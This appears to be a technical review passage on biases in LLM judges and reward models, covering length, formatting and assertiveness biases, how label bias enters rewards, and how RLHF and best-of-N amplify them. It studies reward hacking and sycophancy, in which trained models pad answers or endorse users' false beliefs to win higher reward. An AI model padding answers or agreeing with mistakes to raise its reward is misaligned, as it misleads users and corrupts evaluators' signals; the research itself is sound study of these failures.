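The rewriting instructions said to keep all facts and figures and to leave any mistakes uncorrected.

The first experiment used MT-Bench, which has 80 questions with answers from six chatbots. Each judge compared two answers, then compared them again after a distractor feature was added to the losing one. Under the pointwise protocol, the judge scored each answer from 1 to 7, and the answer with the higher score won. The table shows how often the preference flipped.

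| Judge | Pairwise | Pointwise |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2-3B | 32.8% | 9.3% |
| Llama 3.3-70B | 37.8% | 8.8% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 38.0% | 10.2% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 32.3% | 8.9% |

Each of the three features flipped about 35% of pairwise preferences and 9% to 10% of pointwise ones. The larger judges were no more resistant overall. Tripathi and colleagues showed the pairwise judges every pair in both orders and combined the results, so position doesn't explain the gap between the two formats.

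A flip on MT-Bench is a change from the judge's earlier verdict, not necessarily an error, since some readers may find a firmer answer clearer. The second experiment had an objective standard. It used 400 prompts adapted from IFEval, a benchmark of formatting instructions that a program can check, such as a required number of paragraphs. The judges were told to consider only the formatting and to ignore length.

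When both answers complied fully, the pairwise judges called a tie in only 2% to 7% of cases and often picked the answer with the distractor. The pointwise judges gave equal scores in 85% to 93% of cases. Tripathi and colleagues then made some answers break instructions while sounding assertive. The large pairwise judges became much worse at picking the compliant answer, especially when the other answer broke only one or two of the three instructions. Pointwise accuracy hardly changed. Rewriting answers to sound assertive also moved the lowest-ranked chatbots on MT-Bench well up a pairwise leaderboard, but had a smaller effect under pointwise scoring.

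A simple model explains much of the difference. Suppose a judge's impression of an answer is its quality plus a small bonus for surface features. A pairwise judge that has to choose reports only the sign of

(quality of B − quality of A) + (bonus for B − bonus for A).

If a judge must choose between two equally good answers, any bonus for padding, however small, makes the padded one win. Suppose instead that the judge scores each answer separately in whole points, and padding is worth 0.3 of a point. If the judge's impressions are spread evenly between whole numbers, padding lifts the score to the next grade about 30% of the time. The padded answer then wins about 30% of equal pairs and ties the other 70%, rather than winning them all.

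Rounding makes the bias less frequent, but the average score still rises by 0.3. Rounding is probably not the whole explanation, because Tripathi and colleagues used a finer scale by weighting the seven scores by how likely the judge was to give each one. Reading one answer alone may also reduce the bias, because there is no second answer to compare its tone with.

A pairwise label looks the same whether the difference between two answers is large or close to zero. In Yagubyan's results, the two answers to a question differed by an average of only 0.19 points out of 10 when GPT-4o-mini scored them and 0.36 when GPT-4.1-mini did. The judges still picked winners, and about 14% of their verdicts disagreed with the majority verdict of repeated runs.

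Pointwise scoring has its own problems. When two answers differ in quality but get the same score, the tie hides a difference that could have been a useful label. Judges may also use only a small part of the scale. The two judges that Chae and colleagues excluded had put at least 81% of their ratings on two adjacent scores. Judges also differ widely in severity. On much the same material, Claude Opus 4.7 gave other models' sets an average of 3.5 out of 7, while Mistral Large 3 gave 6.0. If a developer replaces the judge halfway through, or the judge drifts towards harsher scores, scores from different times are no longer comparable. A pairwise judge applies the same standard to both answers, so most of the effect of severity cancels out. Bansal, Dang and Grover, cited by Tripathi and colleagues, also found that ratings and rankings can imply different preferences.

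Anand makes the strongest case for pairwise judging. With a single judge and an unlimited supply of prompts, the reliability of a ranking of chatbots approaches a ceiling of

σₛ² / (σₛ² + σₛⱼ²),

where σₛ² is the variance between chatbots and σₛⱼ² is the variance that arises because judges disagree about particular chatbots. More prompts can't reduce the second term. With a general 0–5 scale, the ceiling ranged from 0.60 to 0.79 across four sets of prompts for a panel of nine judges, and from 0.80 to 0.93 for the six current models among them. Pairwise judging reached 0.99, though from only 11 chatbots.

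Anand's result is compatible with Tripathi and colleagues' because this measure is higher when judges agree, whatever they agree on. If every judge favors padded answers, the measure counts differences in padding between chatbots as real differences, which raises the ceiling. Pairwise labels can therefore be both more consistent and more exposed to shared biases.

### A rubric that favours longer answers

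A detailed rubric can help a judge ignore padding. In *Evaluating and Mitigating LLM-as-a-judge Bias in Communication Systems*, Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025) gave judges a rubric that stressed correctness and relevance, and had them score 50 answers and padded versions of the same answers. GPT-4o gave the originals an average of 9.12 out of 10 and the padded versions 8.78. Versions with a factual error averaged 4.00. However, the originals had been selected for their high scores, so padding had little room to raise them, and it might have raised the score of a mediocre answer.

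A checklist can favour length even if the judge applies it perfectly. Suppose a user asks how long to boil an egg for a soft yolk. One answer is "About six and a half minutes, in water that is already boiling." Another gives the same advice and continues for 200 words about egg size, cooling, peeling and toast. An invented rubric might score them like this:

| Criterion | Weight | Short answer | Long answer |
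|---|---|---|---|
| Gives a time between six and seven minutes | 3 | Yes | Yes |
| Says whether the water should already be boiling | 1 | Yes | Yes |
| Explains how egg size changes the time | 1 | No | Yes |
| Explains how to stop the cooking | 1 | No | Yes |
| Explains how to peel the egg | 1 | No | Yes |
| Suggests something to eat with it | 1 | No | Yes |

The short answer earns 4 points of 8, or 0.50, and the long one earns 1.00. Every verdict is correct, so a better judge would give the same result. The bias comes from the criteria, nearly all of which are met by including something. Adding material can help an answer meet such a criterion but will almost never make it fail one, so a policy trained on the rubric can also easily raise its reward by adding material. Adding the criterion "Leaves out what the user did not ask for" would help, but it would need a weight of 4 for the two answers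 to tie, at 8 points of 12 each.

This bias differs from the verbosity bias in Zheng and colleagues' test. Repeating the advice about egg size adds no points, because the criterion counts only once. A test that adds only filler would therefore find no bias in this rubric. To detect the bias, a test would have to add correct material that the user doesn't need.

### People and models as labellers

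People have some of the same biases. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) cites an analysis of human preference data by Sharma and colleagues, who found that people were more likely to prefer responses that matched the user's views. Human labels can therefore contain sycophancy before any model is involved. In direct comparisons, models have often had stronger preferences for surface features than people, as with GPT-4 and length in 2023 and with markdown in Soumik's small study.

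Model judges are usually more consistent than human ones. Anand reports that they agreed with themselves more than human experts did, and far more than crowd workers did. This fits Lambert's rule that AI labels have low noise and high bias, although Yagubyan found considerable noise across repeated runs when two answers were close.

Human judgement may also shift with the rater's condition. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk call a sustained change of this kind a *rater state shift*. They suggest, for example, that raters under prolonged strain might come to prefer answers that offer immediate emotional acknowledgement and unconditional validation. If a fraction f of labels comes from raters in the shifted state, and the shift changes their chance of preferring a certain kind of answer by δ, the overall preference becomes

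p = p₀ + fδ,

where p₀ is the preference without the shift. If a fifth of the labels are affected and δ is 15 percentage points, an even split becomes 53% to 47%. Collecting more labels under the same conditions doesn't reduce this.

Shared working conditions would make the shift harder to detect. Suppose 1,000 raters work in groups of 200, and judgements within a group have a correlation of 0.1. The standard correction for clustered samples divides the number of raters by 1 + 199 × 0.1 = 20.9, so the 1,000 raters provide about as much information as 48 independent ones. The average shift stays the same, but the estimate of it becomes much less precise.

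So far this is only a hypothesis. The numbers are illustrative, and the evidence of psychological strain comes mainly from content moderation and safety labelling. Little of it comes from people who rank answers. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk propose testing the hypothesis by looking for preferences that drift within a work session or after a run of distressing prompts. If labels stay stable once the analysis controls for topic, model version and changes to the instructions, the hypothesis becomes less likely. Outsiders can't run the most direct test, because it needs companies' records of what each rater saw and when.

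A model judge doesn't get tired, but its errors are more correlated than those of a group of human raters. Collecting a million labels from one model averages out its random variation but not its preferences. Adding judges from the same family helps less than it seems to. Among open-weight judges, Anand found about twice as much disagreement between model families as within them. A model judge can also change during data collection, because some of the model names developers use point to whichever version is current. Soumik used such names for GPT-4o and both Gemini models, and warns that the same test may reach a different version later.

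## How does a bias in the labels enter the reward, and why does training enlarge it?

A reward model can learn to favour long answers whether or not the judge prefers them. This can happen in three ways, each of which leaves different evidence. In *copying*, the reward model reproduces a bias in the labels. In *confounding*, longer answers in the data really were better, and the reward model uses length as a proxy for quality. In *shortcut learning*, the reward model relies on length more than the best fit to the labels would, because length is easier to learn than quality.

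### Copying

Suppose the judge's choices follow

P(A preferred to B) = σ( q(A) − q(B) + b[ℓ(A) − ℓ(B)] ),

where q is the quality of an answer, ℓ its length, and b the judge's bonus for each unit of length. This is the Bradley-Terry formula with q + bℓ in place of the reward. A reward model that fits the labels perfectly therefore returns

r = q + bℓ,

up to a constant for each prompt. Its training has worked exactly as intended. More labels from the same judge only bring its estimate of b closer to the judge's own value, and on fresh labels from that judge it will beat a reward model that has learned q alone.

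A feature can enter the reward without influencing the judge. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) describes a test in which researchers added a sycophantic opening phrase to 80% of the chosen responses and 20% of the rejected ones in existing preference pairs. The pairs were already labeled, so the phrase could not have affected the judgments. But if the additions are independent, 64% of pairs have the phrase only on the chosen response and 4% have it only on the rejected one. When only one response has the phrase, the odds are therefore 16 to 1 that it is the chosen one, and the best fit to these labels adds ln 16 = 2.77 to the reward of any answer that opens with the phrase.

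### Confounding

Now suppose the judge chooses only on quality, but the longer answer is the better one in 70% of pairs. A reward model whose only input was length would learn to predict a 70% chance that the longer answer is preferred, which corresponds to a reward gap of ln(7/3) ≈ 0.85. It would apply the same gap to two equally good answers of different lengths, even though the judge would have no preference between them.

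Real reward models see more than length, and Moya, Semendinger and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization*, worked out what happens when a model can use both kinds of feature. They analysed DPO with a simple policy whose log-probabilities are weighted sums of features, which makes training equivalent to fitting a Bradley-Terry reward of the same form. They also assumed that reward differences are small. With one measure of quality and one of length, their solution for the weight on length reduces to

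w is proportional to m(ℓ) − [s(qℓ) / s(qq)] m(q).

Here m(ℓ) and m(q) are the winners' average leads in length and quality, s(qℓ) is the average product of the two leads, and s(qq) is the average squared lead in quality. The subtracted term is the lead in length expected from the winners' lead in quality. Length gets positive weight when the winners' average lead in length is greater than this expected lead.

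Moya and colleagues prove that, outside special cases, the reward model gives length some weight if winners are longer on average or if length and quality are correlated. One exception is when the judge's choices depend only on quality and the model measures quality perfectly. The two effects then cancel, and length gets no weight, however closely it tracks quality in the data.

Confounding therefore depends on the model measuring quality imperfectly. Suppose the differences in quality and length between paired responses each have a variance of 1 and a correlation of 0.5, and the judge considers only quality. With a perfect measure of quality, the weights are 1 for quality and 0 for length. If the measure has an error whose variance is also 1, the best fit is 0.43 for measured quality and 0.29 for length. Using length improves the model's predictions because length carries information about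 quality that the noisy measure lacks, so training on more pairs of the same kind would not remove the weight on length.

This reward would do little harm if new answers resembled the old ones. Moya and colleagues divide the error on new data into two parts. One shrinks as the dataset grows. The other comes from changes in the correlation, and more data from the same source can't reduce it. In one of their experiments, a language model learned to choose between hotels by training on pairs in which irrelevant attributes, such as lobby size, correlated with quality. It chose correctly in 92% of new pairs of the same kind, 74% when the researchers suppressed the correlation, and 64% when they reversed it.

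Policy training can itself break the correlation between length and usefulness. People who wrote longer answers for a dataset may have had more to tell the reader, but a policy can add words without adding anything useful. If added words raise the reward, training does nothing to keep longer answers more useful.

### Shortcut learning

Confounding may not fully explain the hotel result. The descriptions presumably included the price, distance and rating that determined quality, so a model that fit the data perfectly could have given the lobby no weight. Training doesn't necessarily reach that fit, and the model may learn easy features before it gets there.

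The same analysis by Moya and colleagues suggests that, at the start of training, each feature's weight grows in proportion to the winners' average lead in that feature. Training corrects for quality only later, as the weights adjust to one another. In the example with a perfect measure of quality, the weight on length initially grows half as fast as the weight on quality, although it ends at 0. If training stops early, some of the weight on length remains.

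Features that are simpler to compute are also easier for a reward model to learn. Counting words is much easier than checking a medical claim, and *DynaCF* (2026) lists formatting patterns, markers of confidence and template-like expressions as other likely shortcuts. The way developers collect pairs can create more shortcuts. If the chosen answers come from one model and the rejected answers from another, any habit that distinguishes the two models predicts the label. *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2026) found that length alone was a trivial shortcut in pairs from some Qwen and Gemma models, and that features such as bold text easily separated the two sources in other pairs. The paper links these shortcuts to worse results after DPO, but its evidence is correlational because the researchers judged it impractical to change the features directly in a large and varied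 dataset.

The older experiments by Singhal and colleagues provide more direct evidence. In WebGPT, a set of human comparisons of long answers to questions, the longer answer won only 55.7% of the time. Yet the rewards from the model trained on these pairs had a correlation of 0.72 with length, measured among eight answers to the same prompt. This doesn't prove that length got too much weight. Correlation measures how much of the variation in reward goes with length, so even a small length bonus produces a high correlation if the reward model has learned little else.

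Singhal and colleagues tracked the reward model's confidence on each training pair and found it close to zero for most of them. When the model was confident but wrong, it had nearly always scored the longer answer higher. The longer answer is the preferred one in only 55.7% of pairs, which can't justify much confidence by itself. The model therefore appears to have learned a rule from a small set of easy examples, where length predicted the preferred answer well, and applied it to pairs where length didn't.

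### Telling the routes apart

Ordinary preference data can't show which route a bias took into the reward. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) point out that many different reward functions fit the same comparisons, however many there are, so a spurious feature can be indistinguishable from a relevant one. Identifying the route requires pairs constructed or selected for that purpose.

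| Test | Copying | Confounding | Shortcut learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Show the judge two equally good answers of different lengths | Judge prefers the longer | No preference | No preference |
| Retrain on the judge's labels for pairs in which length and quality are unrelated | Bias remains | Bias disappears | Bias shrinks, perhaps not to zero |
| Compare the weight on length with the best fit to the labels | Equal | Equal, given what the model can measure | Larger |

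Pairs of equally good answers are the most useful, because they also show how large the bias is. Moya, Matlia and colleagues (2026) observe in *Selective Tie Learning* that when two answers differ only in spurious features, the whole reward gap between them is spurious. Suppose the judge picks the longer of two such answers 60% of the time. Copying the judge's preference alone would give a reward gap of 0.41. If the measured gap is 1.0, the other 0.59 must have come from confounding or a shortcut. The planted phrase works in a similar way, with a known target of 2.77.

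Constructing the pairs takes care. *One Bias After Another* (2026) uses school mathematics questions, since a solution can be shortened or lengthened while its answer stays correct. For other kinds of text, researchers usually have a language model rewrite one answer, and the rewrite can change more than they intended. *RATE* (2024) gives an example in which a response starts with a vowel and also contains typing errors. Its reward was −7.6, and a rewrite that no longer started with a vowel got −5.6, so the vowel seemed to lower the reward by two points. But the rewrite had also fixed the typing errors, and a second rewrite that restored the vowel still got −5.6. Comparing the two rewrites correctly shows that the vowel had no effect.

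Singhal and colleagues also discarded pairs until longer and shorter answers won equally often. The reward's correlation with length fell from 0.72 to −0.13 on WebGPT and from 0.55 to −0.09 on a set of technical questions, but only from 0.67 to 0.62 on a set of synthetic conversations. In the synthetic conversations, the reward model may still have been relying on length as a shortcut, or helpful replies may really tend to be longer. Balancing the winners' lengths doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

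### From a 60% preference to a 98% share

Whichever route the bias takes, optimisation then acts on the reward and has no access to its history. Take two answers of equal quality, one long and one short, and a judge who picks the long one 60% of the time. A perfect fit gives the long answer a lead of

ln(0.6 / 0.4) = ln 1.5 = 0.405.

The starting policy writes each answer half the time. As in the derivation of DPO, the ideal policy under a KL penalty multiplies each answer's starting probability by e^(r/β) and rescales. If k = 1/β, so that a larger k means more optimisation pressure, the odds of the long answer are 1.5^k. The table also gives the results when the short answer is better by 0.2, which cuts the long answer's lead in reward to 0.205.

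| Optimisation | Long answers, equal quality | Long answers, short one better by 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 50% |
| k = 1 | 60% | 55% |
| k = 5 | 88% | 74% |
| k = 10 | 98% | 89% |
| Best-of-8 | 99.6% | 99.6% |

At k = 1, the policy writes the long answer exactly as often as the judge would pick it. Any larger k exaggerates the judge's preference. In the right-hand column, the short answer earns reward for being better, but the long answer earns twice as much for its length, so at k = 10 the policy gives the worse answer 89% of the time.

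These values of k are plausible. Singhal and colleagues used a KL coefficient of 0.04, or k = 25, although PPO only approximates the ideal policy. The scale of the reward matters as much as the penalty because, as Lamparth and colleagues explain, multiplying every reward by a constant has the same effect as dividing the penalty by it.

Best-of-N uses only the order of the rewards. With eight draws, each equally likely to be short or long, it selects a short answer only if all eight are short, which happens once in 256 times. It would still select a long answer 99.6% of the time if the judge preferred the long answer only 51% of the time, because the long answer would still rank first.

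This example exaggerates the danger of best-of-N because the two answers differ in almost nothing that affects the reward except length. Suppose instead that quality is normally distributed among both long and short answers, with a standard deviation of 1, and that long ones still get a bonus of 0.405. Best-of-8 then picks a long answer about 64% of the time, because a good short answer often beats a mediocre long one. An ideal KL-penalised policy that had moved equally far from its starting point would write about 65% long answers. A bias therefore grows fastest when little else separates the answers' rewards, as when a policy's answers to a prompt are all about equally good.

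Small biases grow in the same way. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk describe hypothetical raters whose even split shifts to 53% to 47% under prolonged strain, and calculate that this shift adds 0.12 to the reward gap. At k = 10, it multiplies the odds by 3.3, so a policy that wrote the favored answer half the time would write it 77% of the time. The same three-point shift adds more to the gap when the judges already lean one way, since going from 90% to 93% adds 0.39.

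### When does a behaviour become more common?

With more than two answers, it is less obvious what the policy will do. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) gives a general condition. The paper studies models that endorse a user's false belief, but its main theorem applies to any behaviour that can be scored by a bounded number g. For a yes-or-no behaviour, g is 1 if the answer shows it and 0 otherwise.

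The derivation is short. Averages under the starting policy carry the subscript 0. The ideal policy reweights answers by e^(kr), so its average of g is E₀[g e^(kr)] / E₀[e^(kr)]. Subtracting the starting average E₀[g] gives

change in g = Cov₀(g, e^(kr)) / E₀[e^(kr)].

The denominator is always positive, so the behaviour becomes more common exactly when it has a positive covariance with the exponentiated reward among the answers that the starting policy writes. (Shapira and colleagues write β for the pressure k, the inverse of its meaning here.)

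For a yes-or-no behaviour with starting frequency p, the formula becomes

change in frequency = p(1 − p)(M₁ − M₀) / E₀[e^(kr)],

where M₁ is the average of e^(kr) among answers that show the behaviour and M₀ the average among those that don't. In the two-answer example at k = 5, with the short answer's reward set to 0, M₁ is 7.59 and M₀ is 1. The formula gives a rise of 38 percentage points, from 50% to 88%, as before.

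The factor p(1 − p) is small when the starting policy almost never shows the behaviour, and Shapira and colleagues note that a policy confident in its own knowledge is largely protected. This protection weakens as k grows. If the policy initially writes the long answer 1% of the time and the reward lead is still 0.405, training raises that share to 1.5% at k = 1 and to 37% at k = 10.

When the pressure is weak, e^(kr) is close to 1 + kr, and the change is roughly k times the covariance of g with the reward itself. The direction of the change then depends only on which group of answers has the higher average reward. Shapira and colleagues also show that at any pressure, the rate of change as k increases is the covariance of g and r under the policy at that point. In the two-answer case, growth therefore speeds up until the policy writes each kind of answer half the time, then slows as one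 kind becomes more common.

Strong pressure can make agreement fall instead of rise, because e^(kr) gives far more weight to the highest rewards. Suppose every agreeing answer has reward 1, while 99% of correcting answers have reward 0 and the remaining 1% have reward 3. Agreement rises at first because its average reward is higher. Once k exceeds about 2.2, the rare corrections with reward 3 carry enough weight to push agreement below its starting level.

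The version for best-of-N replaces the exponentiated reward with a power of the reward's rank. Let U(y) be the fraction of the starting policy's answers whose reward is no higher than that of answer y. Then

change in g = N · Cov₀(g, U^(N−1)).

With N = 8, an answer at the 90th percentile of reward becomes 3.8 times as likely, and one at the median becomes one-sixteenth as likely. A behaviour spreads if it is over-represented among the top-ranked answers, even if their rewards are only slightly higher than the rest. The theorem assumes no ties in reward, so the two-answer example, where most of the eight draws tie, requires the direct count given earlier.

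### Which labels produce the gap?

The remaining step goes back from the reward to the labels. Comparing two agreeing answers only helps to order the agreeing answers, and the same holds for two corrections. What sets the two groups apart is the *mixed pairs*, in which one answer agrees with the user and the other corrects the user. Shapira and colleagues summarise these with a bias statistic. Under the Bradley-Terry model it is

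B = E[ ln( P(y₁ preferred to y₀) / P(y₀ preferred to y₁) ) ],

where y₁ is a random agreeing answer and y₀ a random correcting one. B is the average log-odds that the agreeing answer wins. If the Bradley-Terry model can represent the preferences exactly, the gap in average reward between the two groups equals B. A positive B in the labels thus guarantees that weak optimisation will increase agreement.

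The share of wins doesn't give the same guarantee. Suppose 90% of agreeing answers each beat a correction 60% of the time, and the other 10%, perhaps because they endorse something dangerous, win only 1% of the time. Agreement is favoured in nine pairs out of ten and wins 54% of all comparisons. But the average log-odds are

0.9 × 0.405 + 0.1 × (−4.595) = −0.09,

so the average reward favours correction. A few heavy defeats outweigh many narrow wins. Shapira and colleagues prove that this can happen however large the share of wins, though a share near 100% requires the rare defeats to be almost certain.

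In this example, training can increase agreement even though the average is negative. Weak pressure reduces agreement, mainly by removing the few terrible agreeing answers. Above about k = 0.1, agreement rises past its starting level because the ordinary agreeing answers still score higher than the corrections. At k = 5, a policy that began by agreeing half the time agrees 87% of the time. B is therefore a reliable guide to the first small step of training but a less reliable one to where training ends.

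Human preferences rarely fit the Bradley-Terry model exactly, and when they don't, B can have the wrong sign even for the first step. Shapira and colleagues construct a case with four answers, three of which form a cycle where each usually beats the next. In this case, B is +0.32 but the fitted reward gap is −0.07. They also prove that B has the right sign when it is large enough. If all the probabilities on mixed pairs lie between 10% and 90%, and the reward model's are off by two percentage points on average, the reward gap must be positive whenever B exceeds 0.02 / (0.1 × 0.9) = 0.22, which corresponds to a 55.5% preference.

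### Why would raters prefer agreement?

A positive B means that raters favour whichever side the user has taken, rather than one particular side of a debate. B can therefore be positive for prompts that express opposite views on the same subject, and collecting equal numbers of prompts from both sides would not cancel it.

Shapira and colleagues suggest two reasons for such a preference. A rater may find an agreeing answer more supportive or face-saving, even without sharing the user's belief. Or the rater may hold the same mistaken belief and pick the answer that matches it. If this *self-agreement* is important, the bias should be greatest when the person who wrote the prompt also labels the answers, because the prompt reflects their own beliefs. Shapira and colleagues therefore conjecture that such *author-coupled* labelling produces more sycophantic rewards and policies than labelling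 by independent raters.

They did not test the conjecture, but a straightforward experiment would have the prompt writers and a separate group of raters label the same pairs, then compare B between the groups. If B were similar in both, self-agreement would probably be a minor cause, and changing who labels would do little good.

### The experiment on sycophancy

Shapira and colleagues tested how often rewards favour agreement in practice, using factual questions with a user's view attached. One prompt asks whether muscle can turn into fat without exercise and adds the user's tentative guess that it can. In other prompts, the user challenges an answer the model has already given. For each prompt, they generated 64 answers under instructions to support the user and 64 under instructions to be accurate and correct any mistake. They scored all 128 with public reward models of 0.4 to 7 billion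 parameters, trained on human comparisons.

On roughly 30% to 40% of prompts, the average reward was higher for agreeing with a mistake than for correcting it. This share was similar across the three reward models and slightly higher when the user challenged an earlier answer. The average over all prompts could therefore favour correction even while a large minority of prompts pushed the policy towards endorsing mistakes.

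Shapira and colleagues next split the prompts by the sign of the reward gap and applied best-of-N to answers that a different model wrote without either instruction. As N grew, the selected answers agreed with the user more often on prompts where the gap favoured agreement, and less often on the others. That model was also more sycophantic after reinforcement learning with PPO than before it.

The best-of-N result is partly expected, because the same reward model both measured the gap and selected the answers. It does show that a gap measured on answers one model wrote to specification predicts the effect on another model's ordinary answers. The PPO comparison is closer to real training, but it covers only one pair of models and doesn't isolate the reward gap as the cause.

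The 30% to 40% figure is also uncertain. The instruction to support the user probably changed the tone of the answers as well as their content, and Shapira and colleagues did not control for length or sentiment. Some of the gap may therefore come from the reward models scoring encouraging or confident prose higher. At least one prompt, which asked for the model's favourite colour and suggested blue, had nothing to correct. Shapira and colleagues also used reward models that are small by current standards, partly because they need little compute to run.

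The theorems also rest on idealised assumptions, except the best-of-N theorem, which describes what its method actually does. The theorems about labels assume unlimited comparisons and a reward function that can give any answer any score. Those about reinforcement learning assume that the policy reaches the exact optimum for each prompt separately, but a real policy uses the same weights for every prompt, so training on one can change its behaviour on another.

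The theorems about optimisation hold for any bounded measure of behaviour, so g could also be 1 for answers of more than 200 words and 0 for shorter ones. Each mixed pair would then contain one long and one short answer, and B would be the average log-odds that the long one wins. The algebra is the same, but Shapira and colleagues tested only agreement, so applying it to length is an inference. An equivalent experiment would score long and short answers of equal quality to each prompt, then check whether best-of-N lengthened a second model's answers on the prompts where the long ones had scored higher.

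## How much of the bias is found in reward models and in the models trained on them?

Researchers can measure bias in a reward model much as they do in a judge, by having it score two answers that differ in a single feature. To measure bias in a policy, the model trained with those rewards, they have to compare the answers it writes before and after training. The two measurements don't always agree. Sometimes a feature becomes no more common in the policy's answers even though the reward model strongly prefers it, and a feature can become more common even though the reward model barely seemed to favour it.

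### Reward models compared with people

Bharadwaj and colleagues tested five features: length, structure (mainly lists), jargon, sycophancy, and vagueness, meaning here many broad claims instead of a few specific ones. For each feature, they had GPT-4o rewrite answers to 100 questions to show more of it, then rewrite the results to show less. They compared the two rewrites so that any incidental improvement from rewriting would appear in both.

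Most of the questions used to test for length, structure and jargon were ordinary ones from Chatbot Arena. The sycophancy questions expressed an opinion, such as "Isn't modern art just lazy compared to classical techniques?", and the vagueness questions were about research on language processing. Three people voted on each pair, and the majority vote counted as the human preference. Paid participants voted on four of the features. Judging vagueness called for expert knowledge, so the paper's own authors voted on it, knowing what the test was for.

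Four reward models with 2 to 27 billion parameters scored the pairs. All four had trained on the same collection of preference pairs, published by the developer Skywork. Three prompted judges, GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro, compared the same answers directly. Bharadwaj and colleagues report two measures:

- *Skew* is the share of pairs in which the model prefers the version with more of the feature.
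- *Miscalibration* is the share of pairs in which the model's choice differs from the human majority's.

The reward models chose the longer version in 60.1% of pairs, while people chose it in 33.7%. They chose the version with jargon in 47.5% of pairs, compared with 20.9% for people. They also chose the vague version about 61% of the time, far more often than people did. Their strongest preference was for structured answers, which they chose 89.5% of the time, and people shared that preference. They chose sycophantic answers slightly less often than people, who chose them about half the time.

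The reward models are about as favourable to structure as human voters are, but much more favourable to jargon. If they were compared with an even split instead, structure would look like the worst bias and jargon would not look like a bias at all. *Bridging Human and LLM Judgments* (2025) argues more generally that if the aim is to match people, corrections should be relative to human preferences and not to an absolute standard.

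On average, the reward models disagreed with the human majority on 39.4% of pairs. The rate was 12.6% for structure, 40.6% for sycophancy and over half for jargon and vagueness. These miscalibration rates overstate the bias because they also include noise in the votes. Bharadwaj and colleagues score agreement as 1 when all three voters agree and 2/3 when only two do, leaving out pairs with no majority. Average agreement for length was 71.9%, so the voters were unanimous on only about 16% of those pairs. Three people choosing at random between two answers would be unanimous 25% of the time, although these voters could also call a tie, which makes unanimity rarer.

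The gap in skew is more trustworthy, because random voting pulls the human share towards 50% and would have narrowed the gap between 60.1% and 33.7%. Each human figure is still uncertain by roughly ten points either way, because there are about a hundred pairs per feature.

The prompted judges differed most from the reward models on sycophancy. They chose the sycophantic version in about 75% to 85% of pairs, while people chose it in about 50%. The judges disagreed with people most often about length and vagueness. Developers have since replaced all three judges with newer models, so these figures are weak evidence about the judges in use now.

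### Did the training data teach these preferences?

Bharadwaj and colleagues examined 2,500 pairs from the Skywork data to look for a source of the bias. When only one of the two answers was structured, the label favoured it 65.5% of the time. When only one contained jargon, the figure was 54.4%.

Bharadwaj and colleagues also calculated how strongly each feature correlated with preference on the rewritten pairs. Averaged over the five features, the correlation was −0.12 for people and +0.36 for the reward models. They conclude that reward models turn subtle patterns in the data into exaggerated preferences.

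The difference in sign supports this conclusion better than the difference in size does. Suppose a reward model fits the 65.5% preference for structure perfectly. It scores structured answers higher by ln(0.655/0.345) = 0.64, which decides every pair in which nothing else differs. The model then has a skew of 100% without exaggerating that preference. Noise in human votes also weakens any correlation, and a reward model's choices don't have that noise. But noise alone doesn't turn a positive correlation into a negative one, so the reward models on average favoured features that the voters disliked.

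The evidence points to a different route for each feature:

- **Structure.** The labels favoured it, the reward models favoured it, and so did the new voters. This looks like copying, and arguably what the reward models copied was a legitimate preference.
- **Jargon.** The labels slightly favoured it, but people rejected it in about four pairs out of five when little else differed. That fits confounding, since technical language in ordinary answers may accompany real expertise.
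- **Length and vagueness.** The correlations with the training labels were close to those with the new votes. The labels therefore contained no obvious preference for the reward models to copy. Shortcut learning is a plausible explanation, though a more complicated form of confounding could have the same effect.

These are inferences, because nobody asked the original labellers to judge the rewritten pairs or retrained the reward models on balanced data.

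Bharadwaj and colleagues' description of the original labels as human choices doesn't fit the whole collection. It combines several datasets, including HelpSteer2, OffsetBias and WildGuard, and Zhu, Tan and colleagues (2025) note in *CHARM* that OffsetBias was constructed with the help of language models. Bharadwaj and colleagues don't separate the pairs by source, so the 65.5% can't be read as a rate for people. If models supplied some of the labels and people cast the later votes, the apparent confounding in jargon could partly be a difference between human and model judges.

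Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *From Lists to Emojis*, compared the contents of a dataset more directly with the preferences of a reward model. They counted six patterns in 700,000 preference pairs from a mixture of sources, then tested FsfairX, a Bradley-Terry reward model trained on those pairs. They removed each pattern from 200 answers that contained it and had the reward model score both versions.

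| Pattern | Share of preferred answers | Share of rejected answers | Reward model prefers the version with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bold text | 2.40% | 1.74% | 95.5% |
| Lists | 14.99% | 10.77% | 68.5% |
| Links | 2.15% | 1.89% | 64.5% |
| Affirmative tone | 5.58% | 5.19% | 59.5% |
| Exclamation marks | 15.41% | 15.93% | 28.5% |
| Emojis | 0.49% | 0.61% | 15.0% |

The reward model favoured the four patterns that were more common in preferred answers and disfavoured the two that were less common. Ranking the patterns by how strongly the reward model favoured them gives the same order as ranking them by how over-represented they were among preferred answers, except that lists and bold text swap places.

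This is good evidence that imbalances in the data reach the reward, but it can't separate copied bias from confounding, since better answers may simply use more bold text. Another model in the study, Zephyr, didn't follow the imbalances in its data. It was trained with DPO on GPT-4's labels, and it preferred exclamation marks in 72% of pairs even though they were slightly rarer in the answers GPT-4 preferred. It chose bold text in only 37.5% of pairs even though bold text was more common in the answers GPT-4 preferred.

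### Padding, hedging and agreement

Newer reward models don't necessarily favour long answers. *One Bias After Another* tested four recent reward models that were among the most accurate available, and an older one from 2023 built on the small language model DeBERTa. The researchers gave each model a wrong solution and a correct solution to a school mathematics question, and recorded how often the correct one scored higher. They then replaced the correct solution with a padded version. The wrong solutions averaged 184 words, the correct ones 171, and the padded ones 477.

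The table also shows results from two other tests. In the hedging test, the correct answer began "I'm not entirely sure, but I think", while the wrong one was direct. In the agreement test, the user suggested a wrong answer to a question that the reward model got right without the suggestion.

| Reward model | Correct answer wins, concise | Correct answer wins, padded | Accuracy lost when the correct answer is hedged | Agrees with the user's wrong answer |
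|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa (2023) | 49.5% | 83.7% | 9.4 points | 63% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% | 30.6 points | 43% |
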